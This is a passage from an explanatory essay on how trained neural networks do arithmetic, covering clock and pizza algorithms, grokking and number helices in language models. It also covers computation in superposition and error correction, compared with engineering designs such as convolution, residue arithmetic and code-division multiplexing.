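The second bracket depends only on a + b, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

The midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite it. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation

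|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

ReLU units can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Subtracting the absolute values of a point's two coordinates approximates the first coordinate after the point's angle is doubled. When adding 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint of their positions on the circle is (−0.56, −0.70), so the approximation gives 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14, compared with an exact value of −0.20. Repeating the calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.79, compared with an exact value of 0.88. Using the two approximate values, the correct answer, 2, scores 0.81 and the runner-up scores 0.53.

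The pizza method fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although their sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite positions. Other frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

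They also devised a measure called distance irrelevance, which is low when the correct answer's score depends strongly on a − b. It was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. They then trained transformers with various mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. The learned method switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

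However, the two methods describe only a minority of the networks in these experiments. Clean circles appeared in the number vectors of 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer learn the same thing. They studied the first layer of weighted-sum units in hundreds of networks. Before the activation function, most of these units compute approximately

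cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the phases match in every unit, the units together know only the midpoint of the two inputs, so the representation is the pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the units preserve both positions separately, and the representation has the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Transformers with constant or ordinary attention learned the disc. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published learned it, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Networks that receive the two number vectors side by side learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

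That conclusion is probably too strong. Their appendix reports that some first-layer units in transformers with ordinary attention also contain the product terms that the clock requires. On Zhong's measures, the two kinds of transformer overlap a good deal but still show a clear statistical difference.

A different architecture provides better evidence for the clock. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator to add modulo 23, using pictures of the letters A to W as the numbers. Given two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum. In the simplest version, with one picture per letter, products such as cos(wa)sin(wb) dominated the weighted sums entering the activation function, so attention must have done the multiplying, as it does in the clock.

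The disagreement is partly about which stage of the network to examine. A nonlinear unit can turn a sum of cosines into products. For example, squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives a term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). A network can therefore start from the disc of the pizza algorithm and still contain the product terms of the clock algorithm one step later.

### How hundreds of units combine

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain what happens after that first sum. They trained a network with a single layer of 512 ReLU units on all 529 additions modulo 23. Each unit learned one frequency, and its output weights formed a wave with exactly twice the phase of its input weights.

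The mathematics is easiest if the activation function squares its input. A unit with phase φ then adds to the score of candidate c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets is useful, and it is the only one that does not depend on φ. The trained network had many units at each frequency, with phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so the other terms cancelled when the network added up the units' outputs. He and colleagues compare this to majority voting.

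The cancellation does not remove the factor in front of the brackets, which is the square of the factor that weakens the pizza algorithm. Even with every frequency present, it creates false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 9 with p = 23, the correct answer, 12, scores 10.5 in suitable units, while the false peaks at 6 and 18 score 4.75 and all other answers score −1. The network still answers correctly because 12 has the highest score.

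He and colleagues also replaced the activation function after training, without changing any weights. The network kept its perfect accuracy with |x|, x², x⁴ and eˣ, but x and x³ reduced it to about 4%, the level of guessing. This happens because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the x part cancels across units in the same way as the unwanted waves. That leaves |x|, which treats positive and negative inputs alike, as x² does.

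By the same reasoning, the network should also fail with a hard step function. Apart from a constant, a step function gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, as x and x³ do. The units are therefore not acting as logic gates, even though together they produce one of 23 symbols.

### Why training finds waves

At the start of training, each unit's weights are random, so they contain a mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues showed that, with small initial weights, the frequencies within a unit grow almost independently. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out large and its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. Once it gets ahead, its growth accelerates until it dominates the unit. The frequencies a network uses therefore depend partly on its random starting weights.

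This account begins by splitting the weights into waves, so it does not explain why waves are the right components. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data. When a is fixed, increasing b by 1 moves the answer one place round the circle. The data statistics that enter the early gradient have the same symmetry, and waves are the patterns that change only in phase under such shifts. Each frequency can then grow with little interference from the others. The same analysis predicted a different set of frequencies for XOR, and experiments found those too.

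The delay before grokking depends on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Nanda's network memorised its training examples in about 1,400 passes through the data. The waves then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen examples stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the waves did. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, it never jumped.

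Too much weight decay also causes problems. Wang and colleagues gave 10% of their training examples random wrong answers. With no weight decay, the network memorised everything and failed on unseen examples. With a small amount, it both learned the rule and memorised the wrong answers. With five times as much, it learned the rule and ignored the wrong answers. When they doubled that amount, the network could not learn the task.

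Researchers can also miss waves in the weights if they put the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks seemed to need every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few are active when the numbers are ordered as powers of a single number. For p = 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 has an exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, the method adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth power, which is 5, the same as 12 mod 7. A transformer trained on multiplication places the exponents on circles and adds them as it would in modular addition.

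### What the learning rule changes, and what a good fit proves

Gradient descent has many versions, which differ in how they turn errors into weight changes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared a wide range of learning rules on modular addition with p = 31. With some rules, such as feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random weights, networks only memorised the training examples. Every rule that enabled networks to solve unseen examples produced the same kind of wave-based computation.

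The rules differed in how many units contributed. With the optimiser Adam, the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer did. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every unit received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254. A unit stays in use if its learning signal is large compared with the other terms in its update, mainly weight decay.

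How evenly a network spreads its work across its units affects how well it tolerates damage and learns new tasks. The network with evenly spread work tolerated random deletion of units better. When the researchers removed the least-used units first, the network with concentrated work kept its accuracy above 90% until 62% of its units were gone, compared with 20% for the other network. The concentrated network also learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data instead of 1,540, largely by using its spare units.

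Sager and colleagues tested whether a good fit would show which algorithm their networks had learned. They generated artificial outputs from the pizza formula and fitted the clock's waves to them. The waves explained 81% of the variance. Fitting the pizza formula to artificial clock outputs gave the same figure.

The number follows from the formulas. The pizza's scores are the clock's scores times |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Over a full circle, |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the fraction of variance that the two formulas share is

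(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

In most of the trained networks, the clock's waves explained only 0.42 to 0.68 of the variance. By that measure alone, an artificial pizza looks more like a clock than these networks do. Two other tests are more informative. Adding pizza terms to the fit raised the explained variance by 0.19 for the artificial pizza but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in every trained network, far above the range for pizzas. These results are compatible with the torus that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks that, like these, receive their two inputs side by side.

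A large share of the variation in the scores remains unexplained, but it seems to matter little for the answers. In the networks trained with Adam, with or without the rescaling, the fitted waves alone gave the correct answer for every unseen pair.

### Numbers on a helix in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with thousands of other skills. When a model answers a short sum without writing out any steps, it has to find the answer in a single forward pass.

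In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A helix combines a circle with a straight axis. If the circle has period 10, for example, 36 and 46 have the same angle but different heights. The height gives the approximate size of a number and the angle gives its last digit. Interventions showed that the models use this helix for addition and subtraction, and that it also contributes to multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

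Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. In the example with period 10, 36 has an angle of 216° and 59 has an angle of 324°. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5. The evidence for the helix seems stronger than the evidence for the clock, because the pizza algorithm starts from the same circles and can produce outputs that closely resemble the clock's, as Sager's test shows.

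### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a less orderly picture. It argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of units that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. No single unit finds the correct answer, but many units raise its score. One unit raises the scores of 5, 005 and 05 the most, followed by those of less obviously related numbers such as 948 and 891. The paper classifies this unit as responding both to a pattern in the result and to a range of results.

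Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

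The approximate path does not have to be very accurate. If it only narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 is enough to select 95. But a range of more than ten numbers would contain two possible answers with the same last digit.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose that the sum s is on a circle with period 10. The unit

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

outputs 0.1 if s ends in 5 and 0 for every other whole number. A researcher who looked only at this unit's activations would call it a heuristic for answers ending in 5, while one who looked at the whole layer would see a circle. The two paths in Claude also match the two parts of a helix, with the approximate size along the axis and the last digit round the circle.

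Researchers still disagree about how the models combine the two inputs. If the models use one clock-like procedure, it should work about equally well for all sums in the range where the helix is accurate. If they use many separate heuristics, they should fail on some sums, and removing the units for one pattern should mainly affect the sums that match it. A model might also combine methods, computing the last digit with waves and recalling some common sums from memory.

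### The order in which networks learn digits

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied how arithmetic develops during training. They trained transformers with 10.63 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People work out such sums from the units upwards because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units.

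The models still learned the highest digit first when the answers were written backwards, with the units first, although this order should have made the school method easier. They also took longer to learn overall with the reversed order. When they had to multiply a long number by a single digit, they learned the digits of the answer from both ends towards the middle.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to which relationships are most directly visible in the training data. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the sum is more likely to be in the thousands, so the first digit of each number helps predict the first digit of the answer. But the last digit of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer on its own, because the other three numbers make all ten digits equally likely.

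When two numbers are added, knowing whether a column produced a carry helps predict the digit written below it. For example, if one of the digits in a column is a 2 and it produced a carry, the other digit was probably an 8 or a 9, so the digit written below is most likely 0 or 1. A network that already predicts the higher digits well has learned something about the carries, and this seems to help it learn the next lower digit.

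An experiment supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, and their error rates stayed near the 90% expected from guessing. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, the researchers also ran a version that used correct answers but ignored errors in the thousands digit. Error rates for the three lower digits again stayed near 90%.

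In a ripple-carry adder, by contrast, the higher digits depend on the lower ones. But the order in which a network learns the digits does not determine how it calculates once trained. It could learn the highest digit first and still work out the carries from the lowest digit up.

Zhao and colleagues report similar behaviour in larger and pretrained models, and it persisted despite greater size and training on written-out steps. The language models whose two-number sums have been traced in detail were released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models can write out intermediate steps or run a program, so a correct answer to a long sum is little evidence about what they do in a single forward pass.

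### Which parts have an engineering counterpart

The clock has the same steps as a standard method in signal processing. If each number is written as a list of p entries, with a 1 at the number's position and 0 elsewhere, an operation called circular convolution combines the lists for a and b into a list with a single 1 at (a + b) mod p. Engineers often compute circular convolutions by splitting both lists into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplying them frequency by frequency, and transforming back. In the clock, the number vectors contain the frequencies, the multiplication uses the trigonometric identities, and computing the final scores transforms the result back. With p = 7 and all three frequencies, the totals were 3 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the rest. Doubling these totals, adding 1 and dividing by 7 gives the convolution's exact values, 1 and 0. Networks that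 use fewer frequencies approximate these values.

The use of several frequencies resembles residue arithmetic, which stores a number as its remainders for several small divisors. With the divisors 3 and 5, 8 becomes (2, 3) and 9 becomes (0, 4). Adding each pair of remainders modulo its divisor gives (2, 2), and the only number below 15 with those remainders is 2, which is 17 mod 15. No carry passes between the two remainders, so hardware can process them at the same time. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that the answer is unique if no two divisors have a common factor. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned method as an approximate version of this theorem. It has to be approximate when p is prime, because a prime has no smaller divisors except 1. Each frequency instead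 favours a broad set of candidate answers, and only the correct answer scores well on every frequency.

Several smaller parts also have counterparts:

- Some analogue computers multiplied two voltages by squaring their sum and their difference, using xy = ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4. Units that apply a nonlinear function to a sum of waves obtain products in a similar way.
- The network for modular multiplication adds exponents, much as a slide rule adds logarithms.
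- The last-digit path in Claude could be a lookup table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits.
- Measuring instruments such as vernier calipers combine a coarse scale with a fine one that repeats, much like the approximate path and the last-digit path.

Other features of the trained networks have no obvious counterpart in engineered computation. Training favors the frequencies that happened to start out strong, whereas an engineer would choose those that give the widest margin. To multiply two waves, an engineer would build one accurate multiplier, but the trained network uses many inaccurate units whose errors cancel. Its output can have false peaks as long as the correct one is higher. None of these wave-based networks compares the sum with p or then subtracts p, as an engineer's design would.

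## Computing with features that share neurons

In most digital hardware, a wire carries one signal at a time. The wire between two full adders transmits only the carry bit, so an engineer can read that bit by probing the wire. Neurons in trained networks can rarely be read this way, because many of them respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons so that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons.

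### Why sparse features can share

Each feature in a layer has a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. The next layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations along that feature's direction. A layer with d neurons can have at most d directions at right angles to each other. If it has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another. This is called interference.

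Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.28, 0.96). If only B is active, the activations are (0.28, 0.96), and reading A gives 0.28 instead of 0. If both are active, reading A gives 1.28 instead of 1. As long as each feature is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the tightest possible case, in which two features share one neuron. The neuron holds h = A − B, and the next layer reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless A and B are active together, in which case h is 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 10,000. A neuron representing only A would miss B on one input in 100. Sharing stops being better when each feature is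 active half the time.

The same reasoning applies to wide layers. Two random directions among d neurons typically overlap by about 1/√d, and k active features cause interference of about √(k/d). With 1,000 neurons and 10 active features, the interference is about 0.1. The total number of features matters much less, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Features can therefore share neurons with little interference when they are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. For example, a feature for "written in French" would be inactive on most texts.

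A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues also cite networks that mixed features in single neurons even though they had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Computing every pairwise AND

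Storing features in this way is only useful if later layers can compute with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, chose a demanding test, which is to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs when at most a few inputs are on. The direct method gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). That takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. Their construction shares neurons instead:

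1. For each neuron, choose a random subset of the inputs. Give those inputs a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.
2. Set the bias to −1. The neuron then outputs 0 if none or one of its inputs is on, 1 if two are on, and 2 if three are on.
3. To read the AND of a particular pair, average the outputs of all the neurons that receive both members.

Suppose 1,000 inputs feed 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives a random 5% of the inputs. On average, 25 neurons receive any given pair. If four inputs are on, the expected readings are:

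| Members of the pair that are on | Expected reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.10 | 1 |
| One | 0.15 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The errors come from other active inputs that feed the same neurons. A threshold of 0.5 usually gives the right answer, so 10,000 neurons can usually compute what would otherwise take 499,500. But the readings vary, and for a pair with exactly 25 neurons and one member on, roughly one reading in 10,000 exceeds 0.5 by chance. Nearly 4,000 pairs have exactly one member on, so at least one wrong answer among them would be fairly common.

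Hänni and colleagues state in their abstract that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough for m inputs, up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Ignoring those factors, 100 neurons would be enough for 1,000 inputs. In their theorems, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if every input has its own wire, and roughly as √m if the inputs are in superposition. The exponent 2/3 applies to deep networks, in which each layer computes about m gates instead of all the pairs.

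The saving is in neurons and not in weights. Every AND that a later layer uses needs its own set of readout weights.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The logarithmic factors are enormous at realistic sizes. With separate input wires, the proven number of neurons is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. An error limit of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to 2.5 trillion. Taken at face value, the guaranteed version would then be larger than the direct method, which needs about 500 billion neurons. Designs without a guarantee can be much smaller, as in the example with 10,000 neurons.

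The theorems also assume that inputs are 0 or 1 and that only a few are on. Hänni and colleagues think features with graded or multiple values may be common in real networks, and they consider it an open question whether even a large fraction of real features are sparse.

They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. The AND of two inputs can be read by adding the outputs of the neurons in which the inputs' weights have the same sign, subtracting the other outputs, and rescaling. The result makes it more plausible that training could find something similar, since the ANDs can already be readable before training starts. But it also weakens a common kind of evidence. Reading "French AND legal" from a layer's activations doesn't show that the network uses that combination, because an untrained layer might contain it too.

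### How many neurons are necessary

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds. It considers one architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with the weights determining which list. The basic argument is that the same m′ ANDs can appear in m′! orders, each needing different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is on the order of m′ log m′.

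For a million ANDs, that comes to about 18.5 million bits. A square matrix of 8-bit weights would need at least 1,520 rows and columns to hold them. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound has the same form if the network may be wrong on a constant fraction of the test inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight.

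Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. Representing m′ sparse features takes only about log m′ neurons, while n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

Hänni's construction uses fewer neurons than this limit but does not contradict it, because the two results concern different tasks. For all pairs of m inputs, m′ is about m²/2, so √m′ is about 0.7m, while the construction needs only around √m neurons. "All pairs" is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Adler and Shavit's network has to be reprogrammable, and its outputs must also be in a shared code.

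### What counts as an error

The number of neurons needed also depends on what kinds of mistakes are acceptable. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stored m features along random directions in a vector with d entries. For each pair of features, a separate threshold gate reads their sum, which should be 0, 1 or 2. They calculated how large d must be under two standards. The stricter one requires the expected number of wrong gates to approach zero, while the other only requires the probability that every gate is right to approach one.

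The standards differ because errors cluster. If one input in 10,000 made 50,000 gates fail, the expected number of errors would be five per input, even though 99.99% of inputs had none. Gates share readings, so when interference makes one feature's reading too high, many of the gates that use it can fail together.

The gate's threshold matters as well. Setting it above 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2, leaves more room for extreme readings from pairs with one active member. Many more pairs have one active member than two, and a larger group is more likely to include an extreme reading.

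The table shows their limits for very large m, with k active features and natural logarithms. The last column applies their more detailed first-order formulas to 10 active features out of a million:

| Standard | Threshold | Width in the limit | Width for k = 10, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors near zero | 1.5 | 16 k log m | 2,580 |
| Probably no errors | 1.5 | 8 k log m | 2,190 |
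| Expected errors near zero | Optimised | 4 k log m | 1,520 |
| Probably no errors | Optimised | 2 k log m | 1,370 |

The eightfold difference that holds in the limit shrinks to less than twofold at this size, because log k is not negligible compared with log m. The best threshold for the last row is about 1.63. These widths count only the shared vector, not the roughly 500 billion gates that read it.

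### Removing errors between layers

A reading of 1.10 instead of 1 is harmless if a threshold follows immediately. If the next layer computes with it directly, the error can grow from layer to layer, possibly exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer between each pair of computing layers. The layer does three things:

1. It reads each feature along its old direction.
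2. It writes each feature that is present onto a new random set of neurons, adding 1 to some and −1 to others.
3. It rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

A single weight matrix performs the first two steps together, so no feature needs its own neuron. The rounding uses the pairs of ReLUs that approximate a step, with each ramp running from 1/3 to 2/3 of the way between two whole numbers. Several ramps side by side make a staircase, which returns a neuron at 1.2 to 1 and a neuron at 0.2 to 0.

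This rounding restores signals as logic gates do, with a noise margin of 1/3. But a restored neuron holds a small whole number to which several features may have contributed, rather than the single bit held by a wire in a chip. The rounding fails if interference exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features push the same neuron past 2 or −2.

The limit on deep networks depends on how much error the correction layer can tolerate and how much it leaves. With a fixed number of active features and ignoring logarithms, the layer works if the incoming error is below about d^(1/4)/m^(1/2), and it leaves an error of about 1/√d. The process can repeat only if the remaining error is below the tolerated error, which requires m to be less than about d^(3/2), or equivalently d to be greater than about m^(2/3). A network can then imitate a logic circuit with m gates per layer, using twice as many layers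 as the circuit, and give the correct output on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the published argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Adler and Shavit's construction removes the errors completely, so its layers can also run in long sequences. To compute reliably with shared neurons, both designs have to clean up their signals as a digital machine does, even though no single neuron stands for a bit.

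### Codes in small trained networks

People designed these networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for similar structures in small networks trained with gradient descent and called the mechanism they found feature channel coding. In their introductory example, a designed layer computes x₃ AND x₆ along with two other ANDs. The channel for x₃ AND x₆ consists of neurons 4 and 10. Inputs 3 and 6 each have weight 1 on these two neurons and weight 0 on all the others. Each of the two neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), so it turns on when both inputs are on.

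Channels can overlap. Suppose the channel for x₂ AND x₄ consists of neurons 4 and 7. If only x₂ and x₃ are on, neuron 4 receives both and outputs 1, but neurons 7 and 10 each receive only one and stay at 0. Both channels then average 0.5, compared with 1 for a true AND, so a threshold of 0.75 gives the right answers.

Adler and colleagues found the channels in the trained networks by sorting weights into positive, negative and zero, without running the networks on any inputs. Channels appeared in networks that had learned several types of logical formula and in one that had learned a simplified, one-dimensional vision task. They could extract the whole computation from the weights for the vision task and for formulas made of ANDs joined by OR, with no negations. They also observed channels forming gradually during training.

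Longer formulas need more channels. When the network ran out of room for more channels, its accuracy broke down and it did not seem to switch to another method, which supports the idea that it relied on them. But most of the tasks were explicitly Boolean, so it isn't surprising that the networks learned something like logic. The trained units also used "soft" logic, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b), with graded signals and a threshold b that training adjusted. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer, which leaves little need for correction between layers.

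A second line of research used a task that doesn't involve logical operations. A network with 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which about two are nonzero at a time. Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this task in 2025, and their network beat the simple strategy of handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed a little of each input into the targets for the other inputs.

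Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing. Under the usual squared error, the network again ignored half its inputs. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it handled all 100 about equally well. The change matters because higher powers give large errors more weight relative to small ones. One error of 1 adds 1 to the loss under either rule, but 16 errors of 0.3 add 1.44 with squares and only 0.13 with fourth powers.

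The network gave each input a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input to the neurons in its codeword averaged 0.34, and its weights to other neurons averaged −0.02. To test the code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword. In every case they tried, the strongest output was the one for the second input. A simplified network with the same codewords and only three adjustable numbers had an error 13% higher than the original's, while the strategy of ignoring half the inputs had an error about 28 times the original's.

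So gradient descent can find a code for computing in which features share neurons, and the code resembles the random subsets in Hänni's construction. But in this task, gradient descent found such a code only when minimizing an unusual measure of error. The outputs were also systematically too small, which limited leakage into inactive outputs.

### Tests on large language models

Large models are harder to test because nobody has a complete list of their features. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. One such dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, had about 12 million directions in use. Dictionary directions can overlap or split one feature into several, so that number isn't a count of features. Shi and colleagues found no study that listed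 the features readable in a trained layer and showed that they outnumbered its neurons.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes an indirect measure of superposition. It uses the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to transmit its features without interference. If the estimate is larger than the actual number of neurons, the layer is in superposition. The measure's accuracy is limited by the quality of the autoencoder, and because it concerns storage, it can't show how the network computes.

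Error correction is a better sign of computing, because a network has more reason to clean up its signals if it will go on to use them. Correction should also treat feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by adding small disturbances to the activations of language models. They modelled the effect of a disturbance with parts x₁, x₂ and so on along different features as depending on

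(|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p + …)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is ordinary length, so a disturbance of length 1 counts the same whether it lies along one feature or is spread over two. With p = 4, it counts as 1 along one feature but only 0.84 if spread evenly over two. A value of p above 2 therefore means that the network responds less to disturbances spread over many features, as it would if it removed small errors in each one.

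The researchers found that p was above 2 for directions from three methods of finding features, including sparse autoencoders, and about 2 for random directions and for the directions in which the activations varied most. In a small model with known features, p was above 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones.

This is the most direct evidence so far that large models restore shared signals. It is consistent with error correction, but it doesn't identify which units would perform the correction or show that the models compute ANDs with overlapping channels. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) connects the test to the correction step that sets the d^(3/2) limit in Hänni's construction. Nobody has yet found such a rounding layer in a language model.

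### Shared signals in engineering

Communications engineers routinely have several transmitters share a channel. In code-division multiplexing, the transmitters use the same frequency at the same time, each with its own code. Suppose transmitter A has the code (1, 1) and transmitter B has (1, −1), and each sends a bit as +1 or −1 times its code. If A sends +1 and B sends −1, the channel carries (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). To recover A's bit, the receiver multiplies this signal by A's code entry by entry, adds the products and halves the sum, which gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The same steps with B's code give (0 − 2)/2 = −1.

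These two codes are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but a channel with two time slots has room for only two such codes. Many systems allow some overlap. GPS satellites transmit on the same frequency with codes that are only nearly perpendicular, and receivers tolerate the interference, much as the next layer of a neural network tolerates interference between features.

Compressed sensing is closer to superposition because it recovers more values than it has measurements, if most of the values are zero. When k of m values are nonzero, on the order of k log(m/k) measurements are enough. The method searches for the sparsest set of values that fits the measurements, which takes many steps of computation. If a single set of readout weights has to work for every input, the number of measurements needed grows nearly as k². One layer of a network can apply weights and then an activation function,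 and Shi and colleagues list the exact requirement for that combination as an open problem.

A layer in superposition can have redundancy like that of an error-correcting code, which uses more wires than there are bits. The layer has far fewer neurons than features, but the number of features is a poor measure of how much information it carries. Specifying which 10 of a million features are active takes only about 178 bits, while the narrowest vector in the table of widths has 1,370 entries. The extra neurons make error correction possible, as the extra wires do in an engineered code. Some engineered codes, known as sparse superposition codes, even send a message as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

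Engineered software can share bits in a similar way. A Bloom filter records which items are in a set by turning on a few bits for each item, at positions that a fixed formula determines. Different items share bits, so even this entirely digital structure has interference and sometimes reports an item that nobody added.

Superposition is therefore foreign to logic design but not to engineering in general. Computing on signals while they are still mixed is less common. A phone separates its own signal from the others before decoding the message, whereas Hänni's neurons compute ANDs without separating the inputs. Vector-symbolic architectures are designed to do the same, representing symbols as long random vectors and operating on their sums.

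Logic designers have good reason not to share wires in this way. The bits inside an adder are 1 about half the time, and when signals are active that often, representing two of them on one neuron works no better than representing only one.

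## Networks written by hand and circuits found by search

People design chips out of logic gates, whereas a trained network consists of weighted-sum units whose weights were set by a search procedure. If the two compute differently, the cause could be their components or the way they were produced. Two less common kinds of machine, neural networks designed by hand and gate circuits found by search, help to separate these causes.

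| Material | Designed | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | Ripple-carry adders, nearly all commercial chips | A chip configuration evolved in 1996, logic gate networks trained by gradient descent |
| Weighted-sum units | A network that computes the MD5 hash, hand-written adders | Ordinary trained networks |

Search here includes both gradient descent and evolutionary methods such as genetic algorithms.

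### A hash function made of ReLUs

In 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle consisting of a complete neural network, including its weights. The network took text as input and almost always output 0. Solvers had to work out what it computed.

The network applies MD5, a function that turns a text into 16 bytes in a way that is hard to reverse, and compares the result with 16 stored bytes. It outputs 1 only if all of them match. For a computed byte v and a stored byte x, the comparison is

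ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

| v − x | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
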